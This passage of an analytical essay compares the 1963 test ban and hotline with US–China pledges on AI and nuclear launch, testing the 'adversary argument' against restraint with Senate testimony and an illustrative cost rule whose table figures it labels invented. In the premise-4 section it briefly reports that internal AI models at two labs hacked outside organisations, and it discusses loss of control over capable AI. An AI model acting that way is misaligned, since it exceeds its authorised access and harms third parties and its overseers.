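# Narrow agreements between rivals: the 1963 test ban, the hotline, and US–China pledges on AI and nuclear launch

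## The agreements and the rivalries they were made in

A narrow agreement is a deal between rival powers that covers one limited activity or risk and leaves their main competition in place. Two of the best known date from 1963. In June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communication link between their capitals for use in a crisis. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the air, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Both superpowers went on building nuclear weapons. Since November 2024 the United States and China have reached several understandings on artificial intelligence and on the control of nuclear weapons. These too deal with particular dangers, and the two countries still compete to build the most capable AI.

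### Nuclear tests and fallout

A nuclear test is an explosion that a state sets off to learn how a nuclear device behaves. Designers want to know whether a new weapon works and how much energy it releases (its yield, measured in tons of TNT). In the 1950s they also used tests to make warheads light enough for missiles to carry, and the armed forces used them to study what blast, heat and radiation do to ships, shelters and equipment. A test also proves to a rival that the weapon exists. A state that stopped all testing in that period could have kept its proven designs, but it would have had trouble relying on a new one. Limiting tests was therefore a military question as well as a public health one.

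Fallout is the mix of radioactive material that comes down after a nuclear explosion. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil, the radioactive material condenses on the particles, and the heavier ones drop downwind within hours or days. A very large explosion also lifts fine debris into the stratosphere, where it can circulate for months or years before coming down, often in rain and thousands of miles away. Some of it enters food. Iodine-131 passes through milk and collects in the thyroid gland, and strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium, lodges in bone. If the explosion is deep enough underground, most of this material stays in the rock. A state can therefore greatly reduce the fallout other people receive by moving its tests underground, without giving up testing.

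Fallout became a public issue in 1954. On 1 March, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands of the Marshall group and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone that Washington had announced. The crew of 23 fell ill with radiation sickness, and the boat's radio operator died that September. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* describes how alarm grew as it became clear that debris had reached every region of the world, and how people came to fear cumulative contamination of the environment and genetic damage. Negotiations on ending tests opened in May 1955 in a United Nations subcommittee of five states, including both superpowers, and ran for eight years.

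Fallout was a promising subject for rivals to discuss because it fell on the testing state's own citizens as well as on everyone else, and because it gave neither side a military advantage.

### From the Cuban missile crisis to the test ban

The Soviet Union and the United States were allies in the Second World War, but by the end of the 1940s they led opposing blocs, and from 1949 both had nuclear weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech*, events including the Soviet grip on Eastern Europe, North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast "We will bury you!" had persuaded most Americans that they faced an implacable enemy.

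In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island, and for about two weeks the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Kennedy's main fear before the crisis was that the Soviet Union would gain the upper hand. The crisis made him worry more about nuclear war, and about how the risk would grow as more countries acquired the bomb. In March 1963 he told reporters that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, up from four.

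Kennedy made the change public on 10 June 1963 in a speech at American University in Washington. His staff had kept its content from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case they tried to stop it. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, part of the official record of American diplomacy, summarises its argument that total war made no sense in the nuclear age and that both blocs had a deep interest in "halting the arms race." Kennedy also announced that high-level talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests would soon begin in Moscow, and that in the meantime the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev later told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

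On 20 June, in Geneva, American and Soviet representatives signed the hotline agreement, which EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* traces to the two governments' trouble communicating during the Cuban crisis. On 25 July negotiators in Moscow settled the text of a test ban, and on 5 August the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed it. The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October. It was narrower than what Kennedy had announced in June, because it allowed underground tests as long as the debris stayed within the testing state's borders.

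### The contest over AI

Today's rivalry concerns a technology that private companies build and sell. A modern AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large number of internal values until the model does well on examples and tasks. Frontier development, the training of models more capable than any that exist, takes great numbers of specialised chips, so chips have become one of Washington's main tools against China.

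The United States leads in AI, and three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly released models. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind. The gap in chips may be wider. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His estimate deserves some caution because he speaks for one of the rivals. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under an American licence is the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. On 16 November, three days before the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further tighten limits on Chinese access to chips, including those in overseas data centres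 that Chinese customers rent.

American officials treat the country's lead in AI as a form of protection. President Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use to break into computer systems. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, was more open about the difficulty after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, when he acknowledged a "competing tension" between wanting guardrails on AI and wanting to "maintain an advantage" (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*).

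When news of planned AI talks came out in July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, and they expected more American curbs, which they thought would only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. If Beijing shares this view, it may take an American offer to talk as a sign of weakness and expect American restrictions to spur Chinese firms on.

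Few observers expected the two governments to agree to slow down. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged a week before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that neither country was ready to, though they had plenty to talk about. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely and saw an opening for cooperation on the worst risks. The understandings that the two governments have reached are of that smaller kind:

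- **16 November 2024, Lima:** Presidents Biden and Xi affirm the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (the Lima statement).
- **23–25 September 2026, Washington:** Presidents Trump and Xi agree on government talks about AI (the AI Dialogue) and on a communication link for AI incidents (the AI incident channel).
- **19 November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi agree that humans must be involved in major military actions that use AI (the Shenzhen understanding).

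None of the US–China pledges is a treaty, and some are recorded more formally than others. The Lima statement is one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting. It is not binding, and the other government may publish a different account. In this case, the official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn.

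Washington and Beijing each issued a list of the September agreements. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers. The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Both lists describe the same dialogue and the same channel, so the difference is harmless in itself, but it shows how little the two governments need to have in common to announce an agreement. In May, both had already proclaimed a relationship of "strategic stability" after the Beijing summit. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two readouts closely and concludes that the governments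 meant different things by the phrase.

The Shenzhen understanding is the least documented of all. Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the leaders met. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### What makes an agreement narrow

On the day of the hotline agreement, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and said he hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow. Here, an agreement is narrow when its subject is similarly limited and the parties know their main contest will go on. Three similar kinds of restraint are easy to confuse with narrow agreements.

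A general arms limit caps the main competition between rivals. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, one of the things they were competing over most directly. The 1963 test ban did not limit the number of warheads or missiles. A comparable limit for AI would cap frontier development, perhaps by setting a maximum amount of computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The United States and China have not agreed to any such cap.

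Kennedy's promise of 10 June on atmospheric tests was unilateral. The Soviet Union signed nothing, and the United States remained free to withdraw the pledge. Kennedy told his audience that the declaration was "no substitute for a formal binding treaty".

A treaty among many states may also restrain rivals, but that is often not its main purpose. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow largely agreed on this issue, and both wanted that promise from other countries.

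The 1963 test ban does not fit any of these categories perfectly, and "bilateral" describes it only loosely. Britain, which had its own nuclear weapons and took part in the negotiations, was one of three original parties, and the treaty's third article opened it to every state. It still belongs among narrow agreements because everything else depended on the bargain between the two superpowers. The amendment rules reflect this, since no change can pass without the consent of all three original parties, however many other states have joined. The preamble proclaims general disarmament and an end to the arms race as the parties' principal aim, but their actual commitment was to stop setting off nuclear explosions in certain places.

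The test ban forbade certain conduct, and the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding also concern conduct, though much more loosely. The hotline, the AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel only make it easier for governments to talk. That is useful in an emergency and puts neither side at much of a disadvantage in the race, since nobody has to give up a weapon or a research programme.

Because these agreements required the rivals to give up so little, it is unclear what they prove. Opponents of restraint often make what may be called the adversary argument: a country must not restrain a dangerous technology, because its rival will not stop, or will cheat, and so will gain a decisive lead. Critics of the test ban made this argument about the Soviet Union, and it is now a common reply to proposals for slowing frontier AI development. The agreements of 1963 seem to count against it,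 because they show that bitter enemies can reach an agreement and keep to it. But the rivals may have agreed to give up only what they could without falling behind. Bessent said of the Shenzhen understanding that it had "nothing to do with competition", and he meant this as a point in its favor. If he is right, the understanding may be worth having, but it may avoid the activity the adversary argument is about rather than answer the argument.

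## The adversary argument, premise by premise

On 8 September 2026 Bessent ruled out a halt to AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remark appears in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's case for raising the subject with Beijing anyway. Bessent's reason does not justify his conclusion by itself. If China carried on and nothing much came of it, the United States could still afford to stop. The full argument needs four premises:

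1. The rival will not agree to stop.
2. If it agrees, it will cheat, and we will not find out in time.
3. A rival that continues alone will gain a decisive advantage.
4. That loss would be worse than the danger of continuing.

Either premise 1 or premise 2 is enough to show that a rival would keep going while we stop, so a critic has to refute both. Showing that China would sign an agreement does not show that it would comply. The argument also needs both premise 3 and premise 4, and if either is false, it fails even if the rival is certain to cheat.

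### Premise 1: the rival will not agree to stop

This premise is most convincing when one side is ahead. An equal freeze preserves that lead, so the side behind has a good reason to refuse. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban would slow Soviet progress and "prolong the duration of our technological superiority", according to *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty. China's position today is similar to the Soviet Union's then, because a halt to frontier AI development would leave its models behind America's.

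Yet the Soviet Union signed, and opponents of the treaty had an explanation. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to create the hydrogen bomb, testified that Khrushchev had been unwilling to sign in 1960, but that the Soviets had since completed the "magnificent test series" of 1961 and 1962 and now wanted to keep the Americans from learning the same things. Several senators pressed the administration's witnesses on whether Moscow would ever sign a treaty that did not favour it alone. With this reasoning, it is hard to see what could count against the premise, because a rival's refusal to sign confirms it and a rival's agreement is taken as a sign of a hidden advantage.

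A rival can also have its own reasons to stop. Kennedy's officials suggested that Moscow's included fear of nuclear war, the cost of armaments and worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, added the Soviet quarrel with China. In the Senate debate of 11 September, recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he argued that Moscow had already accepted an open breach with Beijing by signing, and was unlikely to have done so for a treaty it meant to ignore.

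The Center for American Progress makes a comparable case about the Chinese Communist Party. It argues that talks need self-interest on both sides but can begin before there is trust. An AI system that escaped control and caused chaos across the country could threaten the Party's hold on power, and the think tank suspects Beijing most fears an American company rushing out a dangerous model under commercial pressure. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but he could also want Chinese companies to train the strongest models.

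Bessent's other remarks are less absolute than his famous one. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that in May 2026 he said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of the American lead. Eight days after he ruled out a pause, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that he was open to talking to China about common dangers. These positions are consistent, since countries can discuss risks without stopping anything. But if China is willing to talk because it is behind, Bessent's firm prediction that it will never accept limits needs more support than he gave it.

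Beijing can make the same argument about Washington. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump rejects calls to slow down, even though the heads of leading American laboratories support a coordinated slowdown. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Trump said at his September meeting with Xi that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official who heard this could reasonably conclude that the Americans won't pause. Each government then treats the other's refusal as evidence that it won't pause, and neither finds out whether the other would have accepted an offer.

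Trump's reason also differs from Bessent's. Someone who says "we would stop if they would" has a reason to test whether the rival is willing. A Chinese offer to stop would not change the mind of someone who wants to stay ahead in any case, so he has no reason to test for one.

### Premise 2: the rival will cheat

The Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing in September 1961 gave this premise most of its force. In March 1958 the Soviets had announced that they would stop testing if the Western powers did the same. That August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. The Soviets set off two more explosions in early November and then stopped as well. Neither side signed anything. In December 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, began testing in 1960,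 and Moscow warned that it might start again if the French continued.

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after a pause of almost three years. The White House (1961) had called the announcement "atomic blackmail" the day before, and Kennedy complained that the Soviets had acted "without warning". According to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, American intelligence analysts soon concluded that Moscow had probably made the decision in late July, but that contingency preparations at the test sites had been going on for many months. The full estimate, by the CIA (1961), also left open the possibility that the Soviets had tested secretly during the pause and would use the new explosions to follow up the results. This uncertainty gave support to those who doubted that the United States could police a ban on all tests.

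The episode is weaker as proof of cheating, because the pause rested on "exchanges of intentions" rather than a treaty, as Fulbright reminded the Senate, and the Soviets ended it openly. The American analysts thought that Moscow would have preferred Washington to resume testing first. The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure for new tests on both sides. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, and the analysts also believed that the confrontation over Berlin had played a major part.

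The events of 1961 do support a more troubling version of the premise, in which the rival can comply while it prepares in secret, then withdraw openly with a head start, without needing to break the rules. Arms controllers call this breakout. Kennedy (1963) took the lesson seriously, writing in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, "We have no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium on testing."

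In his Senate testimony, Teller described how the Soviets might break out of the treaty. They could develop and install a missile defence without fully proving it, then renounce the treaty in a day and carry out 100 or 500 detonations over the next week. The Americans would be lucky to begin meaningful tests within three months. If the defence failed, Teller said, the Soviets would merely have lost a treaty, and if it worked "they will have won the world."

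Everyone would notice 100 nuclear explosions in a week, but Teller's point was that the Americans would find out too late to do anything about them. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, replied that a delay of a few months would matter little because a typical weapon system takes three to eight years to develop. This is a good answer for most weapons, but it is weaker against Teller's own example, in which the Soviets have already done the years of work and lack only the final tests.

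Some people also doubted that a democracy could stay ready to resume testing. A letter to Kennedy of 24 September 1963, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty* (1963), argued that a free society cannot keep its best scientists working on an experiment that may never happen. The evidence from 1961 is mixed. Fulbright noted that the American laboratories had increased their staff during the pause and that the United States tested underground only two weeks after the Soviets resumed. But atmospheric tests took longer, and Kennedy did not announce them until March 1962, in the address reproduced in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962).

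Critics of the treaty also said that Moscow had broken 50 of 52 agreements. Fulbright thought this tally was a poor guide, because it mixed serious treaties with small matters such as a postponed grant to Yugoslavia. He said that Moscow had broken few comparable treaties since Stalin's death in 1953, apart from those on Berlin, and that those it kept served its interests. That record is somewhat reassuring, but only while keeping a treaty remains in Moscow's interest.

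### Premise 3: a rival that continues alone gains a decisive advantage

Teller thought there was a good chance that the Soviets had already achieved a "decisive lead". Others were also worried about the 1961 tests. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* gives the alarmed reading, that the Soviets had made progress on missile defence, where the United States lagged, and could now get far more explosive energy from each pound of weapon, where the Americans had long been ahead. Teller's case centred on missile defence. He told a Senate subcommittee that an effective system could "upset the strategic balance", as Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported, and that the Soviets were ahead in the field.

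Teller's opponents replied that most of the difficulty in stopping a missile lies in finding it early, telling warheads from decoys and handling many targets at once, and that more nuclear tests would help little with any of that. McNamara named six factors in designing a missile defence, only two of which depended on atmospheric testing. He expected any system the Soviets deployed soon to be no better than Nike-Zeus, which the United States had designed but declined to deploy because it was inadequate. Herbert York, a former Pentagon research chief, thought attackers would always have a large advantage over defenders. McNamara admitted that the ban had a drawback, since underground tests could not fully show how well a warhead would survive a blast. But neither superpower ever built a defence that could stop a full-scale attack by the other, so Teller was wrong on this question.

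Similar fears about AI could still be right. In April 2026 Bessent was discussing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software weaknesses and that the company released to only a few customers. He called it a "step function change" and said that after a jump of that size "it's very difficult to catch up", according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). AI models already help to build their successors. If a better model speeds up the work on the next one, a small lead could grow by itself, in a way that a lead from extra nuclear tests never did.

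The main evidence against the premise is that leads in AI have been short, with the best downloadable Chinese models only months behind. The White House accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusation is correct, the leader loses some of its advantage whenever it sells access to its models. A believer in the premise can reply that a government seeking a decisive lead would keep its best model secret, and that even a few months might be enough if AI research became largely automatic. Nobody knows whether it will work that way. The premise is much harder to dismiss for AI than it was for missile defence, but the case for it is still a forecast, as Teller's was.

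### Premise 4: losing is worse than the danger of continuing

In June 2026 Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). Two days later Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, called the contest "a moral race for our country" and said the United States must not lose it to its "biggest adversary" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In their view, an AI accident would be bad, but a world led by China would be worse.

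Senator Vance Hartke put the point more starkly in the debate of 11 September 1963, when he said that "death is preferable to capitulation to slavery." For someone who believes that, almost no danger from continuing could justify a serious risk of defeat. But Hartke supported the test ban. He did not think signing it risked defeat, because the United States would keep testing underground and stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere.

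York also challenged the premise, arguing that the race itself was making Americans less safe. He told the Senate that a Soviet attack could have killed some millions of Americans in the early 1950s and tens of millions by the later 1950s, and that by the mid-1960s it could kill perhaps 100 million. The danger grew even though the United States was building weapons the whole time. York concluded that the problem had "no technical solution". A country deciding whether to keep competing may therefore have to weigh the risk of defeat against a danger that grows every year it competes.

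The corresponding worry about AI is that people will lose control of very capable systems, whoever builds them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. According to Garekar, Trump and his allies regard the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Some suspicion is fair, because the companies have something to gain from rules that would also bind their competitors, but the incidents happened whatever the companies' motives.

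Someone who accepts the premise has a better reply. If the United States stops and China continues, an uncontrollable Chinese model could still harm Americans. A country that stops alone may therefore suffer most of the disadvantages of losing and gain little safety. This is a strong argument against pausing alone, but it does not apply to a halt that both countries observe, and it gives anyone who takes the danger seriously a reason to seek one.

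### When a wary state should accept a ban

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Suppose the rival has offered to sign, so that premise 1 is out of the way. Take unrestricted competition as the baseline and give it a value of zero. Four quantities then matter:

- *b* is the benefit of mutual restraint, measured against that baseline. The more dangerous the competition, the larger it is.
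- *q* is the chance that the rival tries to cheat.
- *d* is the chance of detecting the cheating in time to prevent the harm.
- *L* is the loss if the cheating succeeds.

Cheating succeeds when the rival tries it and we fail to catch it, which has a probability of *q* × (1 − *d*). Multiplying by *L* gives the expected loss. A wary state accepts the ban if

*b* > *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Premise 2 is that *q* is high and *d* is low. Premise 3 is that *L* is large, and premise 4 is that *b* is small compared with *L*. The words "in time" in the definition of *d* cover Teller's breakout, because a violation that we notice too late counts as one we missed. A state can therefore raise *d* by staying ready to resume testing, as well as by watching more closely.

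The rule assumes that a state keeps the whole benefit even when the rival cheats, which overstates the ban's value. It also treats *q* and *d* as independent, although a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Kennedy (1963) relied on that connection in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* when he argued that no country could be sure of escaping detection. His overall case was very close to the rule, since he weighed the risk from secret Soviet tests against the risk of an unlimited arms race and found the arms race worse.

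The numbers in this table are invented to show how the rule behaves, and the units for *b* and *L* are arbitrary.

| Activity to ban | *b* | *q* | *d* | *L* | Expected loss | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests | 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Underground tests | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | 7 | No |
| Frontier training | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 | No |

The rival is equally untrustworthy in every row. Atmospheric tests have a high *d* because they are hard to hide. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, testified that a violator could not be reasonably sure of hiding an atmospheric test above one kiloton. In the example, the ban passes easily, and it would pass even if the rival were certain to cheat, because the expected loss would rise only to 1. Hartke took a similar position in 1963. He told the Senate to expect the Soviets to break the treaty, but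 thought it would have been useful even if they kept it for only a month.

In the example, a ban on underground tests has a smaller benefit because those tests cause little fallout. Cheating is also much easier to hide, since a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, therefore insisted on a limited number of inspections at the sites of suspicious tremors. If inspections raised *d* from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected loss would fall to 3 and the state should accept, even though the rival's character had not changed.

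In the table, the benefit for frontier training is ten times that for atmospheric tests, and the loss is fifty times as large. With these figures, the halt fails unless *d* is above 0.8. That is a demanding standard, though a state could meet it without trusting its rival any more than it does now. The Center for American Progress is right that talks do not require trust, but a binding halt would need either good detection or a smaller loss.

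Suppose two advisers agree about China. Both set *q* and *d* at 0.5, so they see a one-in-four chance that China cheats and gets away with it. One accepts the figures in the table, expects a loss of 250 against a benefit of 100, and advises the president to refuse. The other thinks a Chinese lead would be serious but temporary, so she sets *L* at 400. She also thinks continued racing could well end in a loss of control, so she sets *b* at 300. Her expected loss is only 100, so she advises signing.

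The two advisers already agree about whether China can be trusted, so arguing about it would not settle their dispute. They disagree about how bad it would be to fall behind and how dangerous it is to go on, and people who debate Chinese intentions often never discuss either question. Better monitoring could persuade the adviser who wants to refuse. His colleague would sign with no monitoring at all, since even then her expected loss would be only 200.

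The rule also suggests that rivals can reach an agreement without changing their opinion of each other if they choose an activity that matters little to their contest, so that *L* is small, or one that is easy to monitor, so that *d* is high. Atmospheric testing has both features in the example. A ban that succeeds because *L* is 20 provides almost no evidence about a case where *L* is 1,000. A ban that succeeds because detection is good is a more useful precedent. If a country could detect secret frontier training as reliably as the table assumes for atmospheric tests, the expected loss from a halt would fall from 250 to 25, and the halt would pass. So the success of the 1963 test ban is encouraging for AI only to the extent that it depended on the ability to detect cheating.

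## The 1963 test ban: an agreement designed to leave the competition in place

The nuclear powers tried for eight years to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests and failed. Once they left out underground tests, their negotiators finished a treaty in ten days. Underground tests were the easiest to hide, and allowing them let weapon designers keep working. Leaving them out of the ban removed both obstacles, so it is hard to say how much the agreement depended on good detection and how much on how little the powers had to give up.

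### The deadlock over inspections

The two sides first disagreed about whether a test ban could stand alone. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a ban as part of a general disarmament plan. Later that year it asked for a separate ban, but the Western powers wanted progress on other arms control first, a condition that Washington and London dropped only in January 1959. In June 1961 Khrushchev himself linked a ban to other arms control, and he held to that position until November. But the "central and most persistent barrier", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, was how to verify compliance.

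In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower that other countries would always notice a nuclear explosion, so a simple promise would be enough. Eisenhower replied that they would probably notice a very large one, but that nobody could be sure about smaller ones in a country as vast as the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring stations could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Because some tremors would remain ambiguous, they accepted that inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites.

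This agreement did not last. American underground tests in late 1958 seemed to show that explosions and earthquakes were harder to tell apart than the Geneva scientists had thought, and officials in Washington concluded that they would need more inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) explains that Air Force analysts had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The Soviets correctly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that a review did not find the error for several years.

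The two sides then argued about the number of inspections. American officials discussed 100 a year in June 1959, and by the early 1960s they usually spoke of 20. They later came down to between eight and ten, then to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev never went above three.

That gap looks small enough to close, but the governments had also not agreed on how large an area a team could search, who would serve on it, or which tremors would justify a visit. Both governments also had motives that had little to do with seismology. Eisenhower liked inspections partly because they would put "qualified observers" inside a closed society, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, opposed any full ban that did not exempt tests too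 small to detect. Even if Khrushchev had accepted five visits, Kennedy might not have got a full ban through the Senate. Better seismometers would have helped, but they probably would not have produced a full ban in 1963.

### An offer that Moscow refused three times

John McCone, one of the first people to press for a partial ban, wanted to keep testing. He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made American nuclear weapons, and in January 1959 he proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would let underground ones continue until the two sides had solved the inspection problem. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles turned him down because he thought the Soviets would walk out of the talks and blame the Americans. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, worried that countries without the bomb could use legal underground tests to acquire one. But in April 1959, with the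 talks stuck on a Soviet demand for a veto over inspections, Eisenhower offered Khrushchev something close to McCone's plan, a ban on tests up to 50 kilometres above the ground. Khrushchev refused and held out for a full ban.

Kennedy and Macmillan made a similar offer on 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviets resumed testing. Such offers were meant partly as propaganda. In *Telegram 356 from Moscow, July 31* (1961), Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, had advised Washington to stir up foreign opinion about fallout, as the Soviets would have done in its place. He thought that enough public pressure might even bring Moscow to agree. Moscow did not agree, and two days after the offer Kennedy complained in a letter to Macmillan (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, in London) that more Soviet explosions had been "the only answer". In August 1962 the two Western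 governments proposed a complete draft treaty banning tests in the air, in outer space and under water, and the Soviets rejected that too.

The Soviets had military reasons to wait. They had not finished their large atmospheric test series of 1961 and 1962, and a partial ban would have moved the contest underground, where the Americans had more experience. Refusing an offer for those reasons is different from refusing every offer, but an American official could not easily have told the two apart at the time. Someone looking only at this record in 1962 would have found strong support for the premise that the rival will not agree to stop.

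### Ten days in Moscow

In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), written by a member of the Joint Chiefs' staff, he did so partly because Washington expected the Soviets to begin another atmospheric series soon, while the Americans would not be ready for their own until the summer of 1964. For about a year, then, he was giving up tests that the United States could not have carried out anyway. The pledge may still have helped, since Khrushchev admired the speech, but it is weak evidence that a country can safely restrain itself first and wait for its rival to follow.

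Few people in Washington expected much from the talks. Three days after the speech, officials met to consider what to take to Moscow. Harriman said they might have to treat the trip as a propaganda exercise. Others thought the main purpose of a partial ban was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and doubted that it would help. The Defense Department preferred a pact against that spread, which at least one of its officials liked as a way to get the government away from a full test ban. Thompson, now back in Washington, brought up the partial ban.

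Thompson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had apparently already discussed it with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. They told him that the United States was ahead in small battlefield nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union could catch up under a treaty that banned only atmospheric tests. It was an odd argument for an arms control agreement, because it encouraged a rival to sign by pointing out that it could go on competing.

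Khrushchev mentioned a partial ban to the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak in mid-June. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, he said he would sign one and blamed the Western powers for blocking a ban on all tests. Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, met him in the Kremlin on 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections. When Harriman assured him that the Americans had no plans to spy, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, but Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

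Khrushchev said the two sides had no differences on the other three environments, so they should sign. Harriman and Hailsham recorded that their governments would have preferred a full ban, but they accepted the partial one. Khrushchev also agreed to drop a reference to France from the Soviet draft, and he did not insist on the non-aggression pact he wanted between the NATO countries and the Soviet bloc.

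He told his visitors that the arms race would go on, because both sides had already carried out enough tests and had an adequate basis for building more weapons. But the ban would reassure the public that nobody was contaminating the air any further, which he considered a big thing in itself. On 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the text, he said publicly that the treaty did not mean an end to the arms race (Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*).

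The records do not establish why Khrushchev changed his mind. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, and he had fallen out with China. He also wanted money for the chemical industry, above all for fertiliser, and told Harriman he would cut missile spending whether or not they reached an agreement. But his remark about having done enough tests fits the timing best, and it supports the suspicion of the treaty's American critics that Moscow agreed to stop only once it had little to lose by doing so.

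### The text

The treaty bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the three forbidden environments. The second phrase covers explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal, because an outside observer could not easily tell them from weapon tests. Parties also may not help anyone else test in those environments.

Late in the negotiations, on 24 July, Kennedy's advisers worried that opponents could read the phrase "any other nuclear explosion" as a ban on using nuclear weapons in war. Harriman's team in Moscow thought reopening the text would do more harm than good. Kennedy still wanted Harriman to raise the point with the Soviets, so that the administration could tell the Senate it had done so.

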